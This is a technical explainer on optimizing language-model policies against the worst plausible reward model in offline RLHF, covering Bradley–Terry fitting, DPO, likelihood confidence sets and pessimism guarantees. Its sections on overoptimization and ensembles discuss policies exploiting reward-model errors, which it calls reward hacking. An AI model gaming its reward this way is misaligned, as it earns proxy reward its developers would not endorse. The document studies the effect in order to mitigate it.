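# Optimizing against the worst plausible reward model in RLHF: the exact max-min problem and its tractable relaxations

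## Preference data, reward models and the case for planning against the worst one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers usually first fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a numerical score, to these judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Because the data are finite, many reward models fit the same judgements about equally well, and they can give very different scores to answers that nobody compared. One remedy is to optimize against the worst plausible reward model, which means considering every reward model that fits the data well and choosing the language model that does best under whichever of them is least favourable to it.

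### What comparisons determine

A prompt $x$ is the text a user sends, and a response $y$ is the text that comes back. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of each response to each prompt, so a language model is a policy. The data are comparisons, in which someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer. The record shows which response won, but not by how much.

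*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two settings by when the comparisons are collected. In offline RLHF, the dataset is complete before training starts, while in online RLHF, developers keep collecting comparisons during training, usually between responses from the current policy. Planning for the worst case applies mainly to the offline setting, where no new comparisons will arrive to correct a bad estimate.

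Getting from comparisons to rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, which nobody observes. Equal rewards give even odds, a difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. For $N$ comparisons, with $y_i^w$ the winner and $y_i^l$ the loser of the $i$-th, the log-likelihood of a candidate reward model $r$ is

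$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w) - r(x_i,y_i^l)\big).$$

The maximum-likelihood reward is the model in the chosen class for which this sum is largest.

Adding any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone to $r$ leaves the likelihood unchanged, however many comparisons there are. Every term of the sum then contains $r(x_i,y_i^w) + c(x_i) - r(x_i,y_i^l) - c(x_i)$, and $c$ cancels. But the shift changes every policy's average reward by the same amount, the average of $c(x)$. So in this setting, the difference between two policies' average rewards is meaningful, but the average reward of a single policy is not.

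### From a reward model to a policy

Once developers have a reward model, they usually look for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\rm ref}$, the reference policy, is the model from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses that are rare under $\pi_{\rm ref}$. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of that departure.

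This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta).$$

Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\rm ref}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Put this expression for $r$ into the objective, and for each prompt

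$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\Big] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy. Raising a response's reward by $\beta$ multiplies its odds by $e$. Adding a shift $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the ambiguity in the reward does not affect the policy here.

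Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same identity in the opposite direction. Any policy $\pi$ that gives positive probability wherever $\pi_{\rm ref}$ does is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$, up to a shift that the Bradley–Terry model ignores. Substituting this reward into the likelihood removes $Z(x)$ and leaves a loss in the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log\sigma\big(\beta\,m_i(\pi)\big), \qquad m_i(\pi) = \log\frac{\pi(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i^w\mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i^l\mid x_i)}.$$

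Minimizing this loss fits the reward and trains the policy in one step, with no separate reward network and no reinforcement learning.

### Overoptimization as selection

Both routes treat the fitted reward as if it were the true one. Suppose that three responses all have a true reward of zero, and that each estimate is unbiased but has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that response and expects its estimated reward will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. This gap grows with the number of responses, and a language model chooses among vastly more than three. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed more generally that choosing the alternative with the best estimate leads to disappointment on average, even when every estimate is unbiased.

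Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized against the proxies by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As optimization continued, the score under the gold model first rose and then fell. It followed $d(a - b\,d)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d(a - b\log d)$ for reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy.

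The fall is more than the three-response example predicts. Gao and colleagues note that if the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy reward brings $\mathrm{Var}(\text{truth})/(\mathrm{Var}(\text{truth})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$ points of true reward. That fraction is always between zero and one, so harder optimization would still increase the true reward, but by less than the proxy reward. For the true reward to fall, the proxy's errors must be worse for some responses than for others.

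*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of such errors, with three responses that have reference probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes acceptability with a spurious score and ranks the rare, worst response highest. It still looks sound on typical output because it ranks the two common responses correctly. The exponential in the optimal policy amplifies the error. If a response with 2% reference probability has an estimated reward 0.5 above all the others, then at $\beta = 0.1$ its odds rise by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and its probability rises to 75%. Only about 4% of pairs drawn from the reference policy would have contained that response, so the data offered little chance of catching the error.

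High accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore poor reassurance. It reflects the reward model's average error on the responses people compared, but the harm depends on its error on the responses that optimization selects, as Liu and colleagues point out.

DPO trains no separate reward network, but it can still overoptimize. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) construct a case with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison, which A wins against B. The DPO loss is lowest when B has probability zero, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between A and C. A policy that gives half of it to C, the worst response, therefore still minimizes the loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, in trained models, the curve Gao and colleagues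 fitted for reinforcement learning also describes DPO-style methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

Terminology varies. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for a measurable decline under a stronger evaluator, and "reward hacking" for any behaviour that earns proxy reward in a way the developers would not endorse. "Overoptimization", the narrower term, is more useful for a method that deals with statistical uncertainty.

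The benefit of more preference data grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. At most $2N$ responses can appear in $N$ comparisons, and the best of $2N$ normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log 2N}$ standard deviations above the mean, so no policy can gain much more than that over the reference. The gain is also at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations when the KL divergence is at most $K$. These bounds imply that the useful divergence grows like $\log N$, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

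The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log N}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, a curve in $\log N$ explained 99.0%, and a curve in $\sqrt{N}$ explained 80.3%. These fits establish that peak gold reward grows very slowly with $N$, but not that it follows the exact square root of $\log N$. In all of these experiments, the judge was a reward model instead of people.

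A larger KL penalty is the obvious defence, but Gao and colleagues found that in their set-up it acted like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved without improving the gold reward at a given distance. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL regularization can also be too weak in theory. It penalizes moving away from the reference policy whether or not the comparisons support the move. Ideally, the penalty would instead depend on how poorly the comparisons support it.

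### Planning against the least favourable reward model

Offline reinforcement learning has a principle for this, pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest value the data allow. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to comparisons with general reward classes. Write $V(\pi; r)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ under reward model $r$, and let $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})$ be the confidence set, which contains every reward model in the class whose log-likelihood on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is within a chosen slack of the maximum. The max-min problem is

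$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})}\;\big[V(\pi; r) - V(\pi_{\rm base}; r)\big].$$

The objective subtracts the value of the baseline policy $\pi_{\rm base}$ because comparisons determine only differences in reward. This cancels any shift $c(x)$ in the reward, which could otherwise lower the minimum without limit.

The three responses A, B and C illustrate the problem. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and people have compared A with B often enough to place A's advantage over B between 0.3 and 0.7, but have never compared C with either. A reward model that scores A, B and C at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 fits these comparisons as well as the true rewards do. A policy trained on that model alone would choose C for its predicted advantage of 0.6 over B, but C's true reward is 0.5 lower than B's. The max-min policy instead maximizes the worst-case advantage over a baseline,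 here "always B". "Always A" has an advantage of at least 0.3. The advantage of "always C" could be as low as −0.7, if B is worth 0.7 and C is worth 0, and moving any probability from A to C lowers the worst case. The max-min policy is therefore "always A", whose true advantage is 0.5.

The 0.3 could not have exceeded the 0.5, because the minimum over a set is at most the value at any member. If the set contains the true reward, the worst-case value of every policy is at most its true value, with both measured against the baseline. This includes the policy that the maximization selects, so its worst-case value cannot be an overestimate. A response with an inflated score under one reward model gains nothing while another model in the set scores it low.

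This approach depends on the true reward being in the set. If every candidate has the same blind spot, the minimum has it too. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that this happens with ensembles (small collections of separately trained reward models), where even members with different pretraining share some failures and reward hacking persists.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also maximizes a minimum, but over groups of users, each with its own reward, in order to serve the worst-off group. In its main example, the majority wants film reviews with positive sentiment and a minority wants them short; training on a single reward gave positive reviews and ignored length. More data would not resolve that conflict, because the groups want different things. In the max-min problem above, there is one true reward, and the minimum reflects uncertainty about it.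 With enough comparisons of the relevant responses, the models in the set come to agree on every difference that matters, and the worst case approaches the truth.

Anyone who wants to use the max-min problem has to make several decisions, roughly in this order. They first decide how poorly a reward model may fit the preference data before it is excluded from the set, and then choose a baseline policy. Next they decide whether to solve the problem exactly or relax it; Zhan and colleagues themselves call the exact planning step computationally hard in general. A relaxed problem still needs a solver, which may be a single training loss or a procedure that updates the policy and reward in turn. Developers who can collect new comparisons must also choose between optimism about untested responses, which exploration calls for, and the pessimism that suits a fixed dataset. The last decision is how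 much weight to give caution relative to fit to the data.

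## Building the set of reward models the data allow

How poorly a reward model may fit the comparisons comes down to one number, the slack $\zeta \ge 0$. With $\hat r$ for the maximum-likelihood reward in a class $\mathcal{R}$, the confidence set in FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, is

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}) = \{\, r \in \mathcal{R} : \ell(r) \ge \ell(\hat r) - \zeta \,\}.$$

Since $\ell$ is a log-likelihood, the set contains every reward model under which the observed choices are at least $e^{-\zeta}$ times as probable as under $\hat r$. At $\zeta = 2$, this factor is about one seventh. The definition works for any class with a likelihood, including neural networks, although nobody can list the members of such a set.

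### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c. People preferred a to b in 70 of 100 comparisons and c to b in 3 of 4, and they never compared a with c. Write $u$ for the reward of a minus that of b, and $v$ for the reward of c minus that of b. The log-likelihood is

$$\ell(u,v) = 70\log\sigma(u) + 30\log\sigma(-u) + 3\log\sigma(v) + \log\sigma(-v).$$

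The likelihood is highest where the predicted win rates equal the observed ones, at $u = \log(70/30) = 0.85$ and $v = \log 3 = 1.10$. A policy trained greedily on this fit chooses c based on four comparisons.

Now take a slack of 2. To find the lowest advantage that the set allows for a, hold $v$ at 1.10 and lower $u$ until the log-likelihood has dropped by 2. This happens at $u = 0.42$, where a's predicted win rate is 60%. The same calculation for c gives $v = -1.00$, a win rate of 27%. The upper limits are 1.30 for a and 4.19 for c. Measured against b, "always a" therefore has a worst case of 0.42 and "always c" a worst case of −1.00, which reverses the greedy choice. (A policy that occasionally answers c does slightly better than "always a", because no single reward model in the set puts both advantages at their lowest limits.)

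### Keeping the true reward in the set

Because people's choices are noisy, some other model usually fits the data better than the true reward $r^*$ does. The set includes $r^*$ only if the slack is at least as large as this difference in fit.

Take a finite class of $M$ reward models that includes $r^*$. For any fixed $r$, the likelihood ratio $\exp(\ell(r) - \ell(r^*))$ has an expected value of exactly 1, because for each comparison, with $o$ running over the two possible outcomes,

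$$\sum_{o} P_{r^*}(o)\,\frac{P_r(o)}{P_{r^*}(o)} = \sum_o P_r(o) = 1.$$

By Markov's inequality, each ratio exceeds $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/M$, so the probability that any of the $M$ ratios does is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore, the log-likelihood of the best-fitting model exceeds that of $r^*$ by at most $\log(M/\delta)$, and a slack of that size keeps $r^*$ in the set. For 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the slack is 9.9. A thousand times as many candidates would add only 6.9.

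Most reward classes are infinite, and for these Zhan and colleagues count brackets instead of models. An $\epsilon$-bracket consists of a lower and an upper function that enclose a model's predicted probability of each outcome for every pair of responses. The gaps between the two functions, added over both outcomes, may not exceed $\epsilon$. The bracketing number $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}(\epsilon)$ is the smallest number of $\epsilon$-brackets needed to enclose every model in the class.

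The proof then applies the previous argument to the upper functions, with $\epsilon = 1/N$. The two probabilities under an upper function can add up to $1 + 1/N$ instead of 1, so the expected ratio over $N$ comparisons is at most $(1+1/N)^N < e$. This leads to

$$\zeta = c\,\log\frac{\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}(1/N)}{\delta}.$$

Zhan and colleagues leave the constant $c$ unspecified, but their proof implies that a slack of $\log(2e\,\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}(1/N)/\delta)$ is enough to keep $r^*$ in the set with probability at least $1 - \delta/2$. For linear rewards with $d$ bounded parameters, the logarithm of the bracketing number is of order $d\log N$, so the slack grows linearly with the number of parameters but only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

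All of this assumes realizability, meaning that $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{R}$. No slack can add a reward that the class lacks.

### From a good fit to accurate reward differences

The set has to include the true reward model, and its members have to be roughly right about the pairs that people compared. A set of every reward model would meet only the first requirement, so it would be useless.

For a finite class, the reason they are is short. The square root of the likelihood ratio for one comparison has an expected value of $1 - h^2$, where $h^2$ is the average squared Hellinger distance between the predictions of $r$ and $r^*$. Over $N$ independent comparisons, the expected value is $(1-h^2)^N \le e^{-Nh^2}$, so a model with wrong predictions falls further behind $r^*$ as $N$ grows. The average squared difference in win probability is at most $2h^2$. Applying Markov's inequality again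 gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $r$ in the set,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P_r(y_1 \succ y_2) - P_{r^*}(y_1 \succ y_2))^2\big] \le \frac{\zeta + 2\log(M/\delta)}{N}.$$

Zhan and colleagues use a version of this bound with the bracketing number in place of $M$. The expectation is over the distribution that produced the compared pairs, so the bound gives no assurance about a response that rarely or never appears in them.

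The max-min problem depends on reward differences, though, and the step from win probabilities to rewards is expensive. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma'(z) = 1/(2 + e^z + e^{-z})$, which is 1/4 at zero and shrinks roughly like $e^{-|z|}$. If all rewards lie in an interval of width $R_{\max}$, an error of $\epsilon$ in a win probability can hide an error of up to $\kappa\epsilon$ in the reward difference, where

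$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\min_{|z|\le R_{\max}} \sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{R_{\max}} + e^{-R_{\max}}.$$

The average squared error in reward differences is then at most $\kappa^2$ times the bound on win probabilities. The factor $\kappa$ is about 5 for a width of 1 and 150 for a width of 5. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that it exceeds 22,000 for rewards between −5 and 5, a width of 10. So the bound requires about 19 million times as many comparisons for a width of 10 as for a width of 1.

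This happens because lopsided comparisons carry little information about the size of a reward gap. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 moves the win rate from 50% to 73%, which a few dozen comparisons can reveal, but raising it from 5 to 6 only moves the win rate from 99.3% to 99.8%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, note that this matters for language models because one response often beats another almost every time, for instance when a question has a single correct answer. They propose keeping the gaps small by collecting new comparisons against a policy that they periodically replace with a better one. This isn't possible with a fixed dataset, where the pairs have already been chosen.

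Still, $\kappa$ appears only in the analysis, not in the definition of the likelihood set. In the three-response example, the slope at a's fitted advantage is 0.21, and this slope largely determines how far a's lower limit lies from the fit. A set built from the smallest slope anywhere in the class would be looser. For example, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes a likelihood set to an ellipsoid around the estimate, and $\kappa$ then multiplies the main term of the squared radius.

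### Choosing the slack in practice

The table shows the example at several slack values. The last column gives the single response with the best worst case when b is the baseline.

| Slack | Lowest advantage of a | Lowest advantage of c | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.10 | c |
| 1 | 0.54 | −0.40 | a |
| 2 | 0.42 | −1.00 | a |
| 3 | 0.33 | −1.48 | a |
| 15.4 | −0.30 | −5.87 | b |

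If the slack is too small, the set can exclude the true reward. Suppose that a's true advantage is 0.85 and c's is −0.5. Response c would win at least three of four comparisons about 15% of the time. When it wins exactly three, the true reward's log-likelihood is 1.15 below the maximum, so a slack of 1 excludes it and a slack of 2 keeps it. At a slack of 1, the worst case for c is an advantage of −0.40, which is higher than its true advantage of −0.5.

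Any slack above about 0.04 produces the choice of a over c here, but too much slack makes every response other than the baseline look bad. Once the slack passes 8.75, the set includes a reward model that rates all three responses equally. No policy has an advantage over b under that model, so the max-min policy is "always b", even though a won 70 of 100 comparisons.

The slack of 15.4 in the last row is what the explicit formula from Zhan and colleagues' proof gives at $\delta = 0.05$, if one encloses the two win probabilities by cutting each into 208 equal intervals. A different proof leads to a similar number. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, derive a likelihood set for linear reward parameters with every constant stated. Their slack is

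$$\log\frac{1}{\delta} + d\log\max\Big(e,\; \frac{2eSL}{d}\Big),$$

where $S$ bounds the length of the parameter vector and $L$ bounds how fast the log-likelihood can change with the parameters. With $S = 3$ and their general bound on $L$, the example gets a slack of about 18. That slack buys more than a single dataset needs, because the guarantee holds at every sample size at once, even when earlier answers determine which pairs people compare next.

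More data solve the problem in this small case. If a had won 700 of 1,000 comparisons, the log-likelihood of the model that rates everything equally would be more than 80 below that of the best fit, while the slack from Zhan and colleagues' proof would have risen only to about 20.

For richer classes, the guaranteed slack can be too large to use. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give a slack for general classes with rewards in $[-S, S]$ whose leading factor is $60(2S+1)$, or 660 when $S = 5$. A reward model that rates all responses equally loses at most $\log 2 = 0.69$ in log-likelihood per comparison against the best fit. With their slack at $\delta = 0.05$, it would take more than 5,000 comparisons to exclude that model, even if another model predicted every choice perfectly. The slack also grows with the number of parameters. If it were $d\log N$, for $d$ parameters and $N$ comparisons, then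 with 100,000 comparisons the constant reward would remain in the set for any class with more than about 6,000 parameters. Reward models built on language models have millions or billions.

Large-sample theory can give a smaller slack, but without a guarantee at finite sample sizes. For a fixed number of parameters, twice the gap in log-likelihood between the best fit and the truth approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. With the two differences in the example, the 95% slack is 3.0 and a slack of 2 has about 86% coverage, though four comparisons of c are too few to trust the approximation. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) takes a related approach to the value of an unknown function at a single point. Its cut-off is a quantile of a known limiting distribution, with no extra quantities to estimate. This gives a usable cut-off for one value at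 a time, but not for a whole class of neural reward models.

Implementations therefore tune the degree of caution. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) analyse the same likelihood set, with the slack stated per comparison, but write that the exact value "cannot be estimated". In practice they train several neural networks on resampled data and subtract a tuned multiple of the networks' disagreement from the reward. Their proof covers the likelihood set, but a handful of trained networks may all miss the least favourable model in it.

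### Distance-based sets and unknown dynamics

One can also limit the distance from the fitted model instead of the drop in likelihood. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) does this for a problem with known rewards but unknown dynamics (how actions change the state of the environment). It keeps every dynamics model whose squared total-variation distance from the fitted one, averaged over the data, is below a threshold. The paper also gives a likelihood version with the same guarantee and notes that it is generally easier to compute. That advantage is smaller for comparisons, where the total-variation distance is the difference between two predicted win rates.

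*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures distance in rewards by summing the squared deviations from the fitted reward differences over the compared pairs. In the three-response example, the condition is $100(u - 0.85)^2 + 4(v - 1.10)^2 \le \beta_k$, where $\beta_k$ is the threshold. If $\beta_k$ is set so that a's lowest advantage is again 0.42, c's advantage ranges from −1.03 to 3.23, compared with −1.00 to 4.19 under the likelihood. The lower limits, which matter for pessimism, are nearly the same, but the upper limits differ because four comparisons barely distinguish a large advantage from a very large one, and the squared distance doesn't account for this.

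When the dynamics are also unknown, Zhan and colleagues build a likelihood set for each step of the dynamics, with its own slack, and minimize over rewards and dynamics together. The dynamics sets are unnecessary for a language model that answers a single prompt, since each new token extends the text. They matter in robotics or medicine, where the result of an action is uncertain. In a small simulated environment, Pace and colleagues found that performance dropped when they removed the pessimism about dynamics from the final policy.

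## Choosing what the worst case is measured against

A set of plausible reward models does not yet say which of them is the least favourable to a policy. That depends on the criterion, and there are three natural ones. With $\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})$ for the set, they are

$$\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})} V(\pi;r), \qquad \max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})} \big[V(\pi;r)-V(\pi_{\rm base};r)\big], \qquad \min_\pi \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})} \Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';r)-V(\pi;r)\Big].$$

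The first, absolute pessimism, uses a policy's lowest value. The second, relative pessimism, is the max-min problem from the first section. The third uses a policy's largest regret, the reward it gives up compared with the best policy for the same reward model.

### Why absolute pessimism fails for comparisons

Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's rewards leaves comparisons unchanged. If the reward class allows unlimited shifts of this kind, every policy's lowest value is minus infinity, so absolute pessimism cannot rank policies.

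Most classes of reward models have bounds, but those bounds then determine what the policy is measured against. Suppose rewards must be non-negative and the class allows any constant to be added to a reward model as long as this holds. The minimum then always occurs at a reward model that gives its lowest-scoring response a reward of zero. A policy's worst-case value is therefore its advantage over the lowest-scoring response, which for a language model is probably gibberish.

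Ensembles have the same problem. If all of one reward model's scores are lower than all of another's, the minimum is always the first model's score, so the second has no influence. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained five reward models for their ensemble baselines and had to standardize each one's scores with a running mean and standard deviation before combining them.

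Fixing the zero point of the rewards amounts to choosing a baseline. Suppose every reward model in the class averages zero over responses from some policy $\nu$, for each prompt. Then $V(\nu;r)=0$ for every $r$, so $V(\pi;r)=V(\pi;r)-V(\nu;r)$, and absolute pessimism in this class is relative pessimism with $\nu$ as the baseline. Regret also fixes a zero point, by giving the best response under each reward model a value of zero, so that no response scores above zero.

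The zero point can change the answer completely. In the earlier example, a beat b in 70 of 100 comparisons and c beat b in 3 of 4, with a slack of 2. Every row below uses the same set of reward models.

| Response with reward zero | Best policy | Its worst case |
|---|---|---|
| b | a 94%, c 6% | 0.44 |
| a | always a | 0 |
| c | always c | 0 |
| the lowest-scoring one | a 94%, c 6% | 0.44 |
| the highest-scoring one (regret) | a 36%, c 64% | −1.21 |

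With c as the baseline, the policy stays at c because four comparisons cannot show that anything else is better. The numbers in the last column are not comparable across rows because each row uses a different baseline.

### The guarantee for a covered policy

FREEHAND uses the relative criterion. Zhan and colleagues prove that its output $\hat\pi$ competes with any target policy $\pi_{\rm tar}$ that the comparisons cover. To state this, write the error of a reward model on a pair of responses as

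$$D_r(x,y,y') = \big[r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big].$$

The coverage coefficient compares this error on the pairs that matter with the error on the pairs that people judged:

$$C = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm tar},\,y'\sim\pi_{\rm base}}[D_r(x,y,y')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_0,\,y'\sim\mu_1}[D_r(x,y,y')^2]}}\right\}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the distributions that produced the two responses in each comparison. A large $C$ means that a reward model can look accurate on the data and still be badly wrong about the target's advantage over the baseline. With the slack from the previous section, their Theorem 1 says that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

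$$V(\pi_{\rm tar};r^*)-V(\hat\pi;r^*) \;\le\; C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}(1/N)/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $c$ is a universal constant and $\kappa$ is the conversion factor from win probabilities to rewards.

The proof is short. Let $A_r(\pi)=V(\pi;r)-V(\pi_{\rm base};r)$ be the advantage over the baseline. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
V(\pi_{\rm tar};r^*)-V(\hat\pi;r^*) &= A_{r^*}(\pi_{\rm tar})-A_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\\
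&\le A_{r^*}(\pi_{\rm tar})-\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})}A_r(\hat\pi)\\
&\le A_{r^*}(\pi_{\rm tar})-\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})}A_r(\pi_{\rm tar}).
\end{aligned}$$

The baseline's value cancels in the first line. The second line holds because the set contains $r^*$, and the third because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case advantage of all policies. The remaining term is the average of $D_r$ for one reward model in the set, with responses from the target and the baseline. This average is at most $C$ times the root-mean-square error on the judged pairs, by the definition of $C$, and the previous section bounded that error.

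The last line no longer contains the output $\hat\pi$, so the data need not cover it, which is the benefit of pessimism. A greedy policy would need the data to be informative about whichever policy looked best, which could be any policy.

The coefficient $C$ depends on the baseline as well as the target. In the three-response example, suppose the pairs are random draws in the observed proportions and the class allows errors in any direction. For the target "always a", $C$ is 1.02 against the baseline "always b" and 5.2 against "always c". The required number of comparisons grows with $C^2$, so using "always c" as the baseline takes about 26 times as many.

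When the baseline is $\mu_1$, $C$ is at most the square root of the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target and under $\mu_0$. This ratio can be very large for long responses. If the target doubles the probability of every token in a 100-token response, the ratio for that response is $2^{100}$. But $C$ can be far smaller if the reward class generalizes well from one response to another, as a linear class may.

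Without such generalization, good coverage of individual tokens isn't enough, as a simplified version of Zhan and colleagues' lower-bound construction shows. Suppose responses have two tokens, each A or B, and the data contain only AB and BA. One reward model gives a point for each A, and another gives a point for each B. Both score AB and BA at 1, so no number of comparisons between these responses can tell the two models apart. But the best response is AA under one model and BB under the other, and any policy falls at least 1 point short of the best under one of them. If annotators had scored each token separately, the data would have distinguished the two models.

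### Doing no worse than the baseline

The baseline's advantage over itself is zero under every reward model. So the best worst-case advantage is at least zero, and if the true reward is in the set,

$$V(\hat\pi;r^*)-V(\pi_{\rm base};r^*) \;\ge\; \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})}A_r(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; 0.$$

This needs no coverage and does not involve $\kappa$. It also holds when the set is larger than necessary, although the policy may then copy the baseline. The policy $\hat\pi$ need not be exactly optimal, since any policy whose worst-case advantage is at least zero is safe.

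The policy may be worse than the baseline if the set of reward models doesn't contain the true reward, or if the solver for the inner minimum stops at a reward model that isn't the least favourable one. In the second case, the computed worst-case advantage is too high. The policy class must also contain the baseline, or at least some policy that does no worse than the baseline under any reward model in the set.

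### Origins in offline reinforcement learning

Absolute pessimism makes more sense when the data include rewards. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses records of states, actions, rewards and next states. For each policy, the method keeps every value function (a prediction of total future reward) that is roughly consistent with these records. It then chooses the policy with the highest minimum prediction at the starting state. This minimum is meaningful because the observed rewards fix the zero point. Like FREEHAND, the method competes with any policy that the data cover.

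The tolerance for inconsistency matters, however. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made the criterion relative so that the method would improve on the behaviour policy, the policy that collected the data, even with a poor setting. In their method, ATAC, the value function $f$ for a policy $\pi$ minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f),$$

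where $\mu$ is the behaviour policy, $f(s,\pi)$ is the average prediction over $\pi$'s actions in state $s$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures inconsistency with the observed rewards and transitions. The policy maximizes the first term.

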